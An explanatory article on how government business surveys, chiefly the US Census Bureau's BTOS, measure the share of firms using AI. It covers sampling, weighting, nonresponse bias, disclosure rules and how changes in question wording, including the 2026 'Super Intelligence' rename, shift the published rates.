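# How Many Firms Use AI: What Official Business Surveys Measure and Show

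## What it means to measure AI use by firms

Governments measure business use of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through surveys. A national statistical agency asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI within a stated period, such as the last two weeks or the last twelve months, and publishes the percentage that say yes. This percentage is called the adoption rate, or use rate. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada all publish such rates. Central banks, academics and private companies also run their own surveys.

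In late 2025, three reputable US surveys put AI adoption at 18, 41 and 78 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve Board staff note, compares them. The 18 percent is the approximate share of firms using AI at the end of the year, from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau conducts every two weeks. The 41 percent is the share of workers who used generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text or images on request) for their jobs, from the Real-Time Population Survey, which academic economists run. The 78 percent is the estimated share of the labor force working at firms that use AI of some kind, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, a survey of senior executives.

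All three figures can be right, since one is the share of firms that use AI, one is the share of workers who use it, and one is the share of workers whose employer uses it. The 18 percent is firm-weighted, meaning that every firm counts once, whatever its size. The 78 percent is employment-weighted, meaning that each firm counts in proportion to its staff. All of a firm's staff count toward the 78 percent if the firm uses AI, even if most of them never use it themselves.

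### Adoption, intensity and the S-curve

Adoption is a yes-or-no measure. A bakery whose owner had a chatbot draft one advertisement last week counts as an adopter, and so does a bank that uses AI in every department. Intensity of use is how much an adopting firm uses AI, including how many functions and tasks it uses AI for, how often it uses it, and how much it spends on it.

Most headline figures are adoption rates, because a yes-or-no question is easy to answer and intensity is hard to measure. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) wrote in July 2026 that its main measure "treats all reported uses as equivalent". As a rough proxy for intensity, the ONS counts how many different AI technologies each adopting firm reports. In June 2026 it also began asking firms how extensively they use AI and what share of their employees use it in daily work.

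The gap between the two quantities can be wide. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including those behind the 78 percent figure. More than two thirds of the executives surveyed regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of possible users over time. An adoption rate measures how far diffusion has gone at a given moment, and a series of rates shows its course. For many past technologies, adoption followed an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it neared a ceiling.

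The shape has two standard explanations, which are compatible. One is that firms learn from each other. Uptake is slow at first because few firms have seen others use the technology successfully, and it slows again when few firms are left to persuade. The other is that firms differ in how much they stand to gain. As the technology gets cheaper and better, it becomes worthwhile first for the few firms with the most to gain, then for the large middle group, and last for the firms with little use for it.

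To illustrate the first explanation, suppose the adoption rate rises each year by 0.8 times the share of firms that use the technology times the share that do not. At 5 percent adoption, the rate rises by about 4 percentage points a year. At 50 percent it rises by 20 points, and at 95 percent by about 4 again. Adoption speeds up and then slows down even though the underlying process stays the same.

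The spread of a technology across firms often follows an S-curve, but some technologies stall, and the ceiling can be below 100 percent. The early part of the curve doesn't show where the ceiling will be, because curves with high and low ceilings look much the same at the start. There is also a curve within each firm, from the first experiment to routine use across the business. The share of a country's firms using a technology could be near its ceiling while use within those firms is still at an early stage.

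### Firms, establishments and employer businesses

The word "business" can mean a company or a single shop, but statisticians distinguish between the two. The Census Bureau's *Statistics of U.S. Businesses Methodology* defines an establishment as a single physical location where business takes place. The bureau's *Annual Business Survey Methodology* defines a firm as consisting of one or more domestic establishments under its ownership or control. A coffee chain with 300 shops is therefore one firm and 300 establishments, and in a firm-weighted rate it counts as much as an independent café. In Britain, businesses with a single site make up 98 percent of all businesses but only about half of turnover and employment (ONS, 2024).

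The main US surveys cover only employer businesses, meaning those with paid employees. They leave out people who work alone, such as freelance translators and consultants, even those who use AI heavily.

In practice, the units surveyed don't always match the definitions. The Census Bureau selects businesses for the BTOS by Employer Identification Number, the number under which a business files its taxes, so a company with several numbers may receive several invitations. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* instructs recipients to answer separately for the business listed in each letter. European statisticians count "enterprises", which are close to firms, while Canada's sample consists of establishments. These differences matter less than differences in whom the agencies ask and what they ask, but they are one reason not to read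 much into a gap of a percentage point or two between countries.

### What makes a survey official

An official survey here means one that a government's statistical agency runs. Its main advantage is the agency's business register, a list of essentially every business in the country that the agency keeps up to date from tax returns and its other surveys. The US register is meant to list all US-based businesses, including the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. The National Academies' *Reengineering the Census Bureau's Annual Economic Surveys* (2018) says that using one register for every business survey has brought considerable gains in efficiency and coordination.

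A register matters because it lets the agency choose firms at random with known odds. If the agency samples one in five of a state's bakeries, each bakery that replies can represent five. A private company has no such list. Ramp, a US firm that sells expense-management software, publishes the share of its customers that pay for AI services. These data are available quickly and record purchases rather than recollections. But Ramp's customers chose to buy from Ramp, and the economist Nathan Goldschlag points out in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that their behavior cannot represent that of American businesses without careful reweighting. He adds that a company may stop publishing its data whenever doing so is no longer worthwhile.

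Statistical agencies also publish their methods and test their questions before using them, which small research teams can seldom do as thoroughly. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), for example, gives the exact formula the Bureau uses to adjust BTOS figures for firms that did not reply. Of the three numbers that opened this discussion, only the 18 percent comes from a survey of this kind.

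Official surveys can still be voluntary, experimental or interrupted. US law requires firms to answer the Census Bureau's large annual survey, but not the BTOS. The Bureau classes the BTOS as an experimental data product, and the ONS labels its equivalent "official statistics in development". When the US government shut down from October 1 to November 13, 2025, the Census Bureau collected no BTOS answers for three consecutive two-week periods, and it will not fill the gap later.

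### The main surveys

The BTOS is the fastest of the large American sources. Each year the Census Bureau draws about 1.2 million employer businesses outside farming and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. Every two weeks it invites one panel to reply online, so each business is invited once every 12 weeks for a year. The Bureau also publishes results every two weeks, so the figures are less than a month old when they appear. But the response rate is low, around 10 percent for the winter of 2025-26 according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The BTOS has carried AI questions since September 2023, and the Bureau added a longer set, the AI supplement, in the winters of 2023-24 and 2025-26.

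The Annual Business Survey (ABS) is slower and more thorough. The Census Bureau runs it with a statistical center of the National Science Foundation and sends it to somewhere between 300,000 and 850,000 firms, depending on the year. Reply is mandatory, and about 63 percent of the firms in the 2024 round complied. The long form leaves room for detailed questions, but AI has to compete for that room: the 2024 round had modules on management practices, intellectual property and other subjects, and none on AI. The delay is the bigger drawback. Firms answered the 2023 survey's AI questions about the years 2020 to 2022, and the Bureau released the results in the fall of 2024. (The name misleads here, because the Bureau labels each round by the year of collection. The 2024 ABS describes 2023.)

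The European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, publishes a yearly survey of technology use in enterprises. National agencies conduct the survey using a model questionnaire from Eurostat, which makes the results more comparable across countries. In 2025, they sampled 157,000 of about 1.53 million enterprises (Eurostat 2025). The survey covers enterprises with at least 10 employees and self-employed persons, and each country can choose whether to include smaller ones. Agencies usually collect answers in the first half of the year, and Eurostat aims to publish the results in December.

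Britain's equivalent of the BTOS is the Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which the ONS began as a survey of the effects of the coronavirus and renamed in February 2021. The ONS sends it to about 39,000 businesses twice a month, including all those with 250 or more employees in the covered industries, and publishes the results four days after each survey closes. Responding is voluntary, and about 27 percent of the businesses did so in June 2026. The survey lists specific technologies, such as text generation with large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or image processing, rather than asking about AI in general. The ONS counts a firm as a user if it ticks any of them.

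Statistics Canada runs the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions every quarter and has included questions about AI use in the spring round since 2024. Canadian respondents report on the past 12 months, while American respondents report on the past two weeks. For the second quarter of 2026, the agency sampled 21,105 establishments and received responses from 9,251, a much higher response rate than the American or British fast surveys get. Collection ended on May 6, and Statistics Canada published *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) on June 11. The agency plans to publish further AI statistics from a new program, TechStat, starting in 2027.

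### What a model can do and what firms do with it

These surveys try to measure deployment, meaning how widely firms use AI. They don't measure capability, meaning which tasks a model can complete, and how reliably, when someone competent sets it up and tests it. Testers can establish on the day of a model's release that it writes working software, but learning whether a roofing company in Ohio does anything differently as a result requires looking at the company.

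AI models can become much more capable without adoption rising for months, because firms still have to hear of a new model, find a use for it, pay for it, train people and satisfy themselves that their data are safe. When the ONS asked British firms what had held them back, difficulty finding a business use, cost and lack of expertise were among the most common answers. A better model helps with some of these problems, but it does little for a firm that sees no use for AI.

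Adoption can also rise without any advance in AI capability, for instance when a software supplier adds AI features to an accounting package that thousands of firms already own. Some of those firms will not know they have AI and will answer no on a survey.

An adoption rate also doesn't show which AI firms use. The Census Bureau's definition covers computer systems that perform "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", and its examples include voice recognition, machine vision and predictive analytics, all of which were in commercial use long before the current chatbots. A factory with a ten-year-old camera system that spots faulty parts can truthfully answer that it uses AI. The trend in the adoption rate is therefore poor evidence of whether models are improving.

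Governments want to know how many firms use AI mostly because AI affects jobs, wages and output when it is put to use. A model that could do half of a paralegal's work doesn't change any paralegal's job until a law firm uses it. According to Allen, adoption data help to answer how AI will affect productivity and employment, whether the enormous investment in AI infrastructure can last, and which sectors are most open to disruption. Goldschlag worries that policymakers with partial answers will get the response wrong. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 called on the main US statistical agencies to study AI's effect on the labor market, and a bipartisan group of senators has since urged them to count the hires, job postings and layoffs that result directly from AI use. The European Union uses Eurostat's survey to monitor progress toward its digital targets for 2030.

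Forecasters need the figures for a related reason. Someone who predicts that AI will raise national output by some amount within ten years is making a claim about capability and a second claim about how quickly firms will take it up, and past adoption rates are among the few hard data that bear on the second. (For some purposes capability is the better guide. One criminal with a strong model can do damage that no survey of firms would register.)

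Even so, the share of firms using AI may be the wrong measure for the forecasts with the most money at stake. Whether the data centers pay for themselves depends on how much computing customers buy, and Allen notes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment. In that case, revenues could be very large even with a modest adoption rate, and the quantity to measure would be how intensively firms use AI.

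## From a sample of firms to a published rate

Bonney and colleagues (2026) estimated from the BTOS that 18 percent of US firms used AI in some part of their business during the winter of 2025-26. About 117,000 businesses replied, out of 1.2 million sampled from the roughly 5.8 million that the survey covers. Calculating the 18 percent from those replies takes some basic sampling theory and arithmetic.

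### The list and the draw

The Census Bureau draws the sample from its Business Register. It excludes farms, railroads, the Postal Service, the central bank, investment funds and trusts, religious organizations, private households, government bodies and any business with receipts under $1,000. Until September 2023 it also excluded businesses with more than one location. The AI questions began that month, so all the AI figures include multi-location businesses.

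The sampling frame, the list from which statisticians draw a sample, is always somewhat out of date. For the sample used from July 2025 to July 2026, the Bureau took businesses from the 2023 register and used the April 2025 register to remove those that had since closed. It did not add new firms, so a company founded in 2024 could not appear. This omission probably lowers the published AI rate a little, because young firms use AI more than old ones, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) found in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*. If the missing firms made up a tenth of all employers and 28 percent of them used AI, the true rate would be 19 percent when the published rate was 18 percent.

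The Bureau then divides the frame into strata, or groups that it samples separately. Most strata consist of one sector in one state, such as construction in Ohio, but four sectors, including mining and utilities, each form a single national stratum so that there are enough businesses in it. Within each stratum, the Bureau sorts businesses by metropolitan area and payroll and picks them at regular intervals down the list, which prevents a sample of only big-city firms or only tiny ones. It samples the same percentage of every stratum, about one business in five.

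A large software company therefore has the same chance of selection as a nail salon, whereas most other Census Bureau surveys pick large firms more often. Equal odds suit a firm-weighted rate but yield few replies from large firms. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement Section B*, the sample contains about 60,000 businesses with more than one location. If a tenth of them reply, that is 1,000 replies in each two-week period, spread over every state and industry. The British survey avoids this problem by inviting all the largest businesses.

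### Two weeks to answer

The Bureau gives its six panels roughly the same mix of industries and places. Businesses answer 24 questions on an online form, which takes just under six minutes on average. The form closes at 11:59 p.m. on the second Sunday, and the Bureau discards anything that arrives later. If someone skips a question, the form shows a warning but lets them move on at the next attempt. A business counts as a respondent if it answers at least one question. The Bureau doesn't edit the answers, so mistakes remain in the data.

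Each panel has four survey rounds a year. In the first, the Census Bureau invites businesses by email if it has an email address for them and by letter if it doesn't. In the later rounds it uses only email. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025), a request to the White House budget office for permission to run the survey, the Bureau planned to contact about 212,788 businesses per period in the first round and about 87,878 in each later one. So nearly 60 percent of the sample would not hear from the Bureau in three of the four rounds.

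This affects how to read the response rate of about 10 percent in the AI supplement, which the Bureau scheduled for the second round. The 10 percent is the share of the whole sample. If the Bureau kept to its plan, it emailed about 527,000 businesses during the supplement, and 117,000 replies would be 22 percent of those. This also helps explain why the Bureau could tell the budget office to expect a response rate of at least 30 percent. It expected 26,500 replies per period, which is 30 percent of the 87,878 businesses to be emailed and 12 percent of the 212,788 in the sample. Most of the nonresponse, then, comes from firms that the Bureau had no way to email, and far less from firms that saw the request and ignored it. The reason firms are missing affects any guess about how they differ from those that replied.

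### Weighting the replies

The published rate is a ratio:

rate = (sum of the weights of firms that answered yes) ÷ (sum of the weights of all firms that answered the question)

Firms that chose "do not know" count in the denominator, a decision that the next section takes up. A firm's weight is the number of businesses it represents, and it has three parts:

weight = sample weight × NAF1 × NAF2

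A firm's sample weight is based on its chance of being selected, and is about five for a one-in-five sample. NAF1 and NAF2 are nonresponse adjustment factors, which raise the weights of firms that replied to make up for similar firms that didn't. NAF1 is calculated within groups of firms of the same state and size, and NAF2 within groups of the same sector and size. The size classes are up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more.

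In an invented example, the Bureau samples 400 businesses with up to 4 employees, half in Ohio and half in Utah. In each state, 100 are restaurants and 100 are software firms. Each business has a sample weight of 5. Sixty businesses reply.

| Group | Sampled | Replied | Answered yes | Weight after NAF1 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio restaurants | 100 | 10 | 1 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Ohio software | 100 | 30 | 12 | 25 | 20 |
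| Utah restaurants | 100 | 10 | 1 | 50 | 66.7 |
| Utah software | 100 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 40 |

In Ohio, 40 of 200 sampled firms replied, so NAF1 is 200/40 = 5, and the weight of each reply rises from 5 to 25. In Utah, only 20 of 200 replied, so NAF1 is 10, and the weight of each reply rises from 5 to 50.

The weights now balance the states but still overrepresent software firms. The 200 sampled software firms should represent 200 × 5 = 1,000 businesses, but their 40 replies have a total weight of 30 × 25 + 10 × 50 = 1,250. NAF2 for software is therefore 1,000/1,250 = 0.8. The 20 restaurant replies have a total weight of 750 instead of 1,000, so their NAF2 is 1.33. Multiplying each reply's current weight by its NAF2 gives its final weight.

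Without weights, 18 of the 60 replies are yes, or 30 percent. With weights, the yes answers sum to 500 out of 2,000, or 25 percent. The weighted figure is lower because software firms in this example were more likely both to use AI and to reply.

NAF2 slightly shifts the state totals that NAF1 had corrected. The Ohio weights now sum to 933 and the Utah weights to 1,067, when each should sum to 1,000. Statisticians can repeat the two steps until both sets of totals fit, which is called raking, but the Bureau does each step only once. Adjusting for state, sector and size in a single step would avoid the problem, but many of those groups would contain fewer than ten replies, making the weights unstable. Even with the two-step method, the Bureau merges size classes when one has fewer than ten replies.

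Because the method is simple, it leaves some differences uncorrected. If software firms in Utah are less likely to reply than Utah firms and software firms in general, no factor corrects for that. The top size class is also very broad. It includes firms with 25 employees and firms with 25,000, so if the larger firms reply less often, the smaller ones stand in for them.

### Sampling error

Another random sample would have given a slightly different rate. The standard error estimates how much the rate would vary from one sample to the next, and the Bureau calculates it using the delete-a-group jackknife. The Bureau splits the sample into ten groups and recomputes the rate ten times, leaving out a different group each time. If the ten results are close together, no single group has much influence on the rate, and the standard error is small. In the usual formula, the variance is nine tenths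 of the sum of the squared differences between the ten results and the full-sample estimate, and the standard error is its square root.

Suppose the full estimate is 18.0 percent and the ten results are 17.9, 18.1, 18.0, 18.2, 17.8, 18.1, 17.9, 18.0, 18.1 and 17.9. The squared differences sum to 0.14. Nine tenths of that is 0.126, and the square root is 0.35 percentage points. The Bureau multiplies the standard error by 1.645 to get a 90 percent margin of error, here about 0.6 points, so the interval runs from 17.4 to 18.6. (Ten groups are not many, and the standard error is itself a rough estimate. A stricter multiplier for ten groups, 1.83, would widen the margin by about a tenth.)

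These figures are invented, but their size is realistic for a two-week period with about 20,000 replies. Successive periods use different panels, so each estimate has its own error of this size, and a change between them must be about 0.8 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error. For the AI supplement, the Bureau pooled all six panels, which cuts the standard error by more than half.

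The jackknife measures only how much results vary between random samples. If all ten groups are biased in the same way, their results agree closely but are all wrong. The Census Bureau says the standard error doesn't measure systematic bias or errors from other sources, such as misread questions, keying mistakes and gaps in the sampling frame. In a survey with a 10 percent response rate, nonresponse bias is the biggest worry.

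### Firms that don't reply

The first AI supplement, in the winter of 2023-24, received about 164,500 replies, a response rate of about 16 percent. The response rate for the second was about 10 percent. By contrast, about 69 percent of firms replied to the mandatory 2018 ABS, the survey used in *AI Adoption in America* by McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023).

A low response rate doesn't prove bias, and the US Department of Labor notes that response rates don't relate well to nonresponse bias. If the firms that reply are like those that don't, a 10 percent response rate is enough. Bias arises when the thing a survey measures is connected with the decision to reply. The weights remove any such connection that runs through state, sector or size class, but not one that remains among firms in the same state, sector and size class. For example, if small Ohio restaurants whose owners use a chatbot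 are more likely to answer an email from the Census Bureau than those whose owners don't, the estimate will be too high.

The size of the error follows from one formula. Call the number of users divided by the number of non-users the odds of AI use, and let *k* be how many times likelier a user is to reply than a comparable non-user. Then

odds among firms that reply = *k* × odds among all firms

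A published rate of 18 percent means odds of 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22. If *k* is 1.5, dividing the odds by *k* gives true odds of 0.146, or a true rate of 12.8 percent. This table gives the true rate for several values of *k*, along with the reply rates that would produce each one if 10 percent of firms replied overall.

| AI users' chance of replying, relative to non-users (*k*) | Reply rate, users | Reply rate, non-users | True AI rate if the published rate is 18% |
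|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 5.9% | 11.8% | 30.5% |
| Two thirds as likely | 7.3% | 10.9% | 24.8% |
| Equally likely | 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 14.1% | 9.4% | 12.8% |
| Twice as likely | 18.2% | 9.1% | 9.9% |

A gap of only a few points between the reply rates of AI users and other firms, which outsiders would not notice, moves the measured AI rate by 5 points or more, compared with a margin of sampling error of 0.6 points. A high response rate limits this error. If 69 percent of all firms had replied, AI users could not have been twice as likely to reply as other firms, because 126 percent of them would have had to reply.

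No one seems to have measured *k* for the BTOS. The Census Bureau writes that it has no direct measurement of this kind of error, and that a precise estimate would require special experiments or independent data. *k* could be above 1, because the form is online, most of the invitations go out by email, and a firm without an email address on file is perhaps less likely to use AI. It could also be below 1, because the people running a fast-growing startup may be too busy to fill in government forms. There is also a decent argument that it's near 1. Most of the BTOS is about sales, staffing and prices, so hardly anyone is likely to reply because they have something to say about AI, as they might to a survey that a consulting firm advertises as being about AI.

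The mandatory ABS provides a crude check on whether the BTOS attracted far too many AI users. If it had, the BTOS figure should have been higher than the ABS figure. Goldschlag instead puts AI use at about 6 percent of firms in the 2023 ABS and about 4 percent in the BTOS in late 2023. The check is weak, though, because the ABS covered three years and the BTOS covered two weeks, which alone would make the ABS figure higher.

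Trends are more reliable than levels because, if *k* stays constant, the published odds double whenever the true odds double. But *k* may not stay constant in a survey whose response rate fell from 16 to 10 percent in two years. If the true rate had stayed at 18 percent while *k* rose from 1 to 1.2, the published rate would have risen to 20.8 percent. That 2.8-point increase is about as large as the whole range of readings, 17 to 20 percent, from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026 in the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A change that large in *k* would be surprising over five months but possible over several years.

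Skipped questions can also bias the rate. The weights compensate for firms that don't reply at all, but when a firm replies and skips the AI question, the Bureau drops it from the ratio for that question. If people skip the question because they find it irrelevant to their business, the published rate will again be too high.

### Blank weeks and new samples

The 2025 government shutdown left a gap in the BTOS from October 6 to November 16. The Bureau published the last results from before the gap on November 20, six weeks late. It had planned to run the AI supplement from October 6 to December 28, but ran it from November 17 to February 8 instead. It also used the sample for 54 weeks, compared with 48 for each of the previous two, which made up for the six lost weeks and left room for the usual 24 collection periods.

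No extension could restore the missing autumn readings. The Bureau also changed the wording of its AI question when collection resumed in November, so analysts have no reading under the old wording from just before the change to compare with the first under the new.

The Bureau also replaces all 1.2 million businesses in the sample at once each summer. The most recent outgoing sample finished on July 26, 2026. Businesses that leave the sample stay out for at least a year, so no firm is in both the old sample and the new one. The Bureau also sends letters again, which reach firms it couldn't email in the previous nine months, and the new frame should include companies too young for the old one. These changes improve coverage, but a jump in AI use between July and August could come from the new sample and not from firms taking up AI. Within a sample year, comparing a panel's results with its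 own from 12 weeks earlier is safer, since the Bureau has invited the same businesses both times.

### Firms that belong to no sector

Large companies often work in more than one industry, as when a supermarket chain also runs a trucking business. The Bureau gets one reply from such a firm and puts the firm in a category called "unclassified", so it counts in the national rate but not in the rate for any sector. Similarly, a company with sites in Ohio and Indiana counts in the national rate but in neither state's rate.

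The Bureau considered asking each establishment separately. Bonney and colleagues reported in 2024 that large companies told Bureau staff in interviews that supplying an email address for every site would be a heavy burden and that they wouldn't do it. Assigning a company's answer to all of its sectors would count that answer several times. The Bureau regards the rule as open to revision.

Leaving multi-sector firms out of sector rates can matter much more when the rates are weighted by employment. Suppose a sector has 100,000 single-sector firms, 15 percent of which use AI, and 2,000 multi-sector firms, half of which do. Including the multi-sector firms would raise the sector's firm-weighted rate only from 15 to 15.7 percent. But if they employed three quarters of the sector's workers, including them would raise the employment-weighted rate from 15 to about 41 percent. The published sector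 figures therefore describe the typical firm in an industry fairly well but its biggest employers poorly. Averaging the sector rates also cannot reproduce the national rate.

### Blank cells

The Census Bureau withholds some estimates and prints an S in their place. One reason is confidentiality, since a table cell based on a few firms could reveal one firm's answer. The Bureau also withholds estimates that are too imprecise, meaning that the standard error is more than half the estimate. Under this rule, it can publish an AI rate of 18 percent with a standard error of 4 points, but not a rate of 2 percent with a standard error of 1.1 points.

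Goldschlag finds that about 28 percent of the observations in the state-level BTOS tables are missing. He attributes the gaps to confidentiality, but the tables use an S for data withheld for either confidentiality or low precision, so some of the gaps may come from the precision rule.

Among small cells, the precision rule is most likely to remove those with little AI use. If all replies carried equal weight, a cell with a true AI rate of 18 percent would need about 19 replies to pass, compared with 76 at 5 percent and 196 at 2 percent. An average over the remaining cells will therefore overstate adoption. In the detailed tables, a blank for a small industry or city is weak evidence of a low rate.

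### The 2026 order on privacy methods

On June 4, 2026, the US Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, changed the rules on how the Bureau may protect confidential answers. The department's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) bans noise infusion, the practice of adding random values to data so that nobody can identify an individual. It makes coarsening, such as rounding or merging categories, the preferred method and allows suppression only as a last resort.

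The order covers everything the Bureau releases as a statistical product. Jarosz, Lee and Dick, who heard the Bureau's leaders explain the order at a statistics conference in August, report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (2026) that it includes experimental products. The BTOS is an experimental product, so the order applies to it.

The BTOS probably loses little under the order. Its methodology, which the Bureau updated on June 23, mentions rounding and suppression, both of which the order permits, and no added noise. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says that most of the Bureau's economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't be affected. It does not name the BTOS, and neither does the Association of Public Data Users, a critic of the order, in its list of products at risk. The large disruptions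 are in household data such as the American Community Survey.

The ranking of methods could still matter. If suppression is a last resort, the Bureau may have to merge small cells where it now prints an S, so users would get one rate for several small industries instead of a row of blanks. That would apply only to cells the Bureau withholds for confidentiality, because the order covers disclosure, while the rule against publishing imprecise estimates concerns quality. Working papers by the Bureau's own economists, including those on the two AI supplements, are exempt if they carry a disclaimer that the views are the researchers' own.

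## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The Census Bureau has worded its main AI question to American firms in three ways since 2023. All three versions covered the last two weeks and let firms answer yes, no or do not know. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), a blog post by a software developer, quotes all three.

| In use from | What the Bureau asked about | Examples on the form |
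|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2023 | Use of AI "in producing goods or services" | Machine learning, natural language processing, virtual agents, voice recognition |
| November 17, 2025 | Use of AI "in any of its business functions" | The same four, at least at first |
| October 19, 2026 | Use of "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" in any business function | SI for data analysis, marketing, product design, coding, customer service, forecasting, pricing and quality control |

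The U.S. Census Bureau introduced the production wording in the second version of the survey, which it announced in *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Expands Scope* (2023).

### From producing goods to any business function

Statistical agencies test new questions in cognitive interviews, in which an interviewer goes through a draft form with someone from a business to learn how that person understands it. In its *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* (2024), the U.S. Census Bureau instructed interviewers testing the second AI supplement to find out whether people could answer the questions as intended, which items gave them trouble, and how long the form took. The Bureau finished two rounds of these interviews on June 20, 2025. It then told the White House budget office, in *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), that the supplement would cover AI use beyond production.

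The Bureau then changed the main question in November and explained why on December 3, about two weeks after it began using the new wording. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the reasons. Some people thought the question didn't apply to them because they did not see their business as "a producer of goods or services". Others answered no, but later in the interview turned out to be using AI for hiring, project management, accounting or research, or through tools that came with their ordinary software.

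The interviews turned up two problems with the production wording. It could mislead firms that should have answered yes, such as a consultant who writes reports with AI but answers no because "goods and services" makes her think of factories. It also left out uses of AI outside production, so a factory whose office manager does the accounts with AI was right to answer no. Both firms answer yes under the any-function wording, so the rise in the rate comes partly from corrected mistakes and partly from uses that the old question didn't cover.

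The measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10 percent in September 2025 to about 17 percent in November. Some of that rise is real growth, because the government shutdown left a six-week gap between the two readings. The old series had taken almost two years to climb from 4 to 10 percent, or about 0.3 points a month, so growth during the gap probably accounts for half a point of the seven-point rise.

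On November 17 the Bureau also attached the AI supplement to the survey and began the second round of contacts, in which it reaches firms only by email and no longer by letter. Neither change is likely to matter much here. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census readings by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the national rate falling from 18.9 to 17.5 percent when the supplement ended in February 2026 and returning to 18.9 four weeks later.

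The jump was very uneven across sectors. The measured rate rose by 47 percent in professional services, which include law firms, accountants and consultants, and by 159 percent in manufacturing. A law firm that drafts contracts with AI is using it in the service it sells, so the production wording already covered much of its use. A manufacturer may well use AI for marketing copy or purchasing before it uses any on the production line, and only the any-function wording covers that. This suggests that newly covered uses account for more of the jump than confused respondents do, since the confusion should have been worst in service firms. (The evidence is soft, because a percentage rise looks bigger when the starting rate is low.)

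### Why no single factor joins the two series

Multiplying every old figure by 1.7, the ratio of 17 to 10, doesn't repair the break because the increase differed by sector. For example, with invented starting rates of 20 percent for professional services and 5 percent for manufacturing, the measured increases give new rates of 29.4 and 13.0 percent. Multiplying by 1.7 gives 34 and 8.5 percent, which is too high for professional services and much too low for manufacturing.

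The ratio between the wordings is

new rate ÷ old rate = 1 + (firms that only the new wording catches ÷ firms that the old wording caught)

The effect of the wording depends on which firms are counted. Among firms with 250 or more employees, Willison's chart of the Census data shows about 12 percent using AI under the production wording in September 2025 and about 30 percent in the first average under the any-function wording. The second figure is about 2.5 times the first, though it includes a few months of growth in AI use.

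The ratio also changes over time. When a firm that used AI only in its back office starts using it in its products, it is also counted in the bottom of the fraction, and the ratio falls. Nobody knows what the ratio was in 2023. It might have been higher than 1.7 if firms were mostly trying chatbots on office chores, or lower if most early users were technology companies with AI in their products. No fixed factor can hold forever, since 1.7 times 60 percent is more than 100 percent. Adding a constant seven points stays under 100 percent for longer but rests on the same guess about the past.

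The Bureau could have measured the ratio by sending each wording to half of a panel in the same two weeks. With about 10,000 replies per half, it would have estimated the national difference between the wordings to within about a percentage point, and a few more rounds would have given usable estimates for the larger sectors. Instead, it switched the whole survey at once, right after a gap in collection, and began a new series.

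Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports that a Census economist who worked on the survey opposed the new wording because it meant starting over and losing the ability to track growth from 2023 to 2025. Kharazian supports it, arguing that much American work happens in back offices and that AI is already changing it there. Ramp has a stake in the argument. Kharazian had been saying for nearly a year that the official figure was too low, and the company's own index, based on what its customers pay for, was far higher. Kharazian seems right about the wording, because people misread the old question. The economist's objection is really that the Bureau didn't ask both versions for a time, which would have cost little.

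The old data still show that AI use in production, as firms understood that phrase, more than doubled in two years, so Kharazian goes too far in calling them worthless. But they can't settle anything about the period after September 2025. That month the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which adoption among the largest firms appeared to slip, from about 14 percent in July to 12 percent in August. In the new series, the rate for firms of that size rises from about 30 to about 40 percent between February and October 2026. The slip may have been a fluke, but the later rise doesn't prove it, because AI use across all business functions can rise while use in production pauses.

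### The change to "Super Intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). According to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. The Bureau changed its form with the collection that began on October 19, citing the order as the reason.

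The new name already had a different meaning. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that AI developers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. A plumber who writes invoices with a chatbot but knows the word in that sense could reasonably answer no. The form's reminder that SI used to be called AI should prevent most such answers.

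The wording may change again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a legal definition. Giella found in early December that the term was still causing confusion and that some agencies still wrote "AI". If a legal definition ends up on the survey form, it could again make new results hard to compare with earlier ones.

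The new wording has so far had little effect on the share of firms answering yes. The share was 24.6 percent in the last survey that used "AI", 24.2 percent in the first that used "Super Intelligence", and 25.0 percent in the next. The initial fall of 0.4 points is within sampling error. But the share had been rising by just over half a point per survey since late July, and at that pace it would have reached about 25.1 and then 25.7 percent. The actual figures were 0.9 and 0.7 points lower, which is about the smallest gap the survey can detect.

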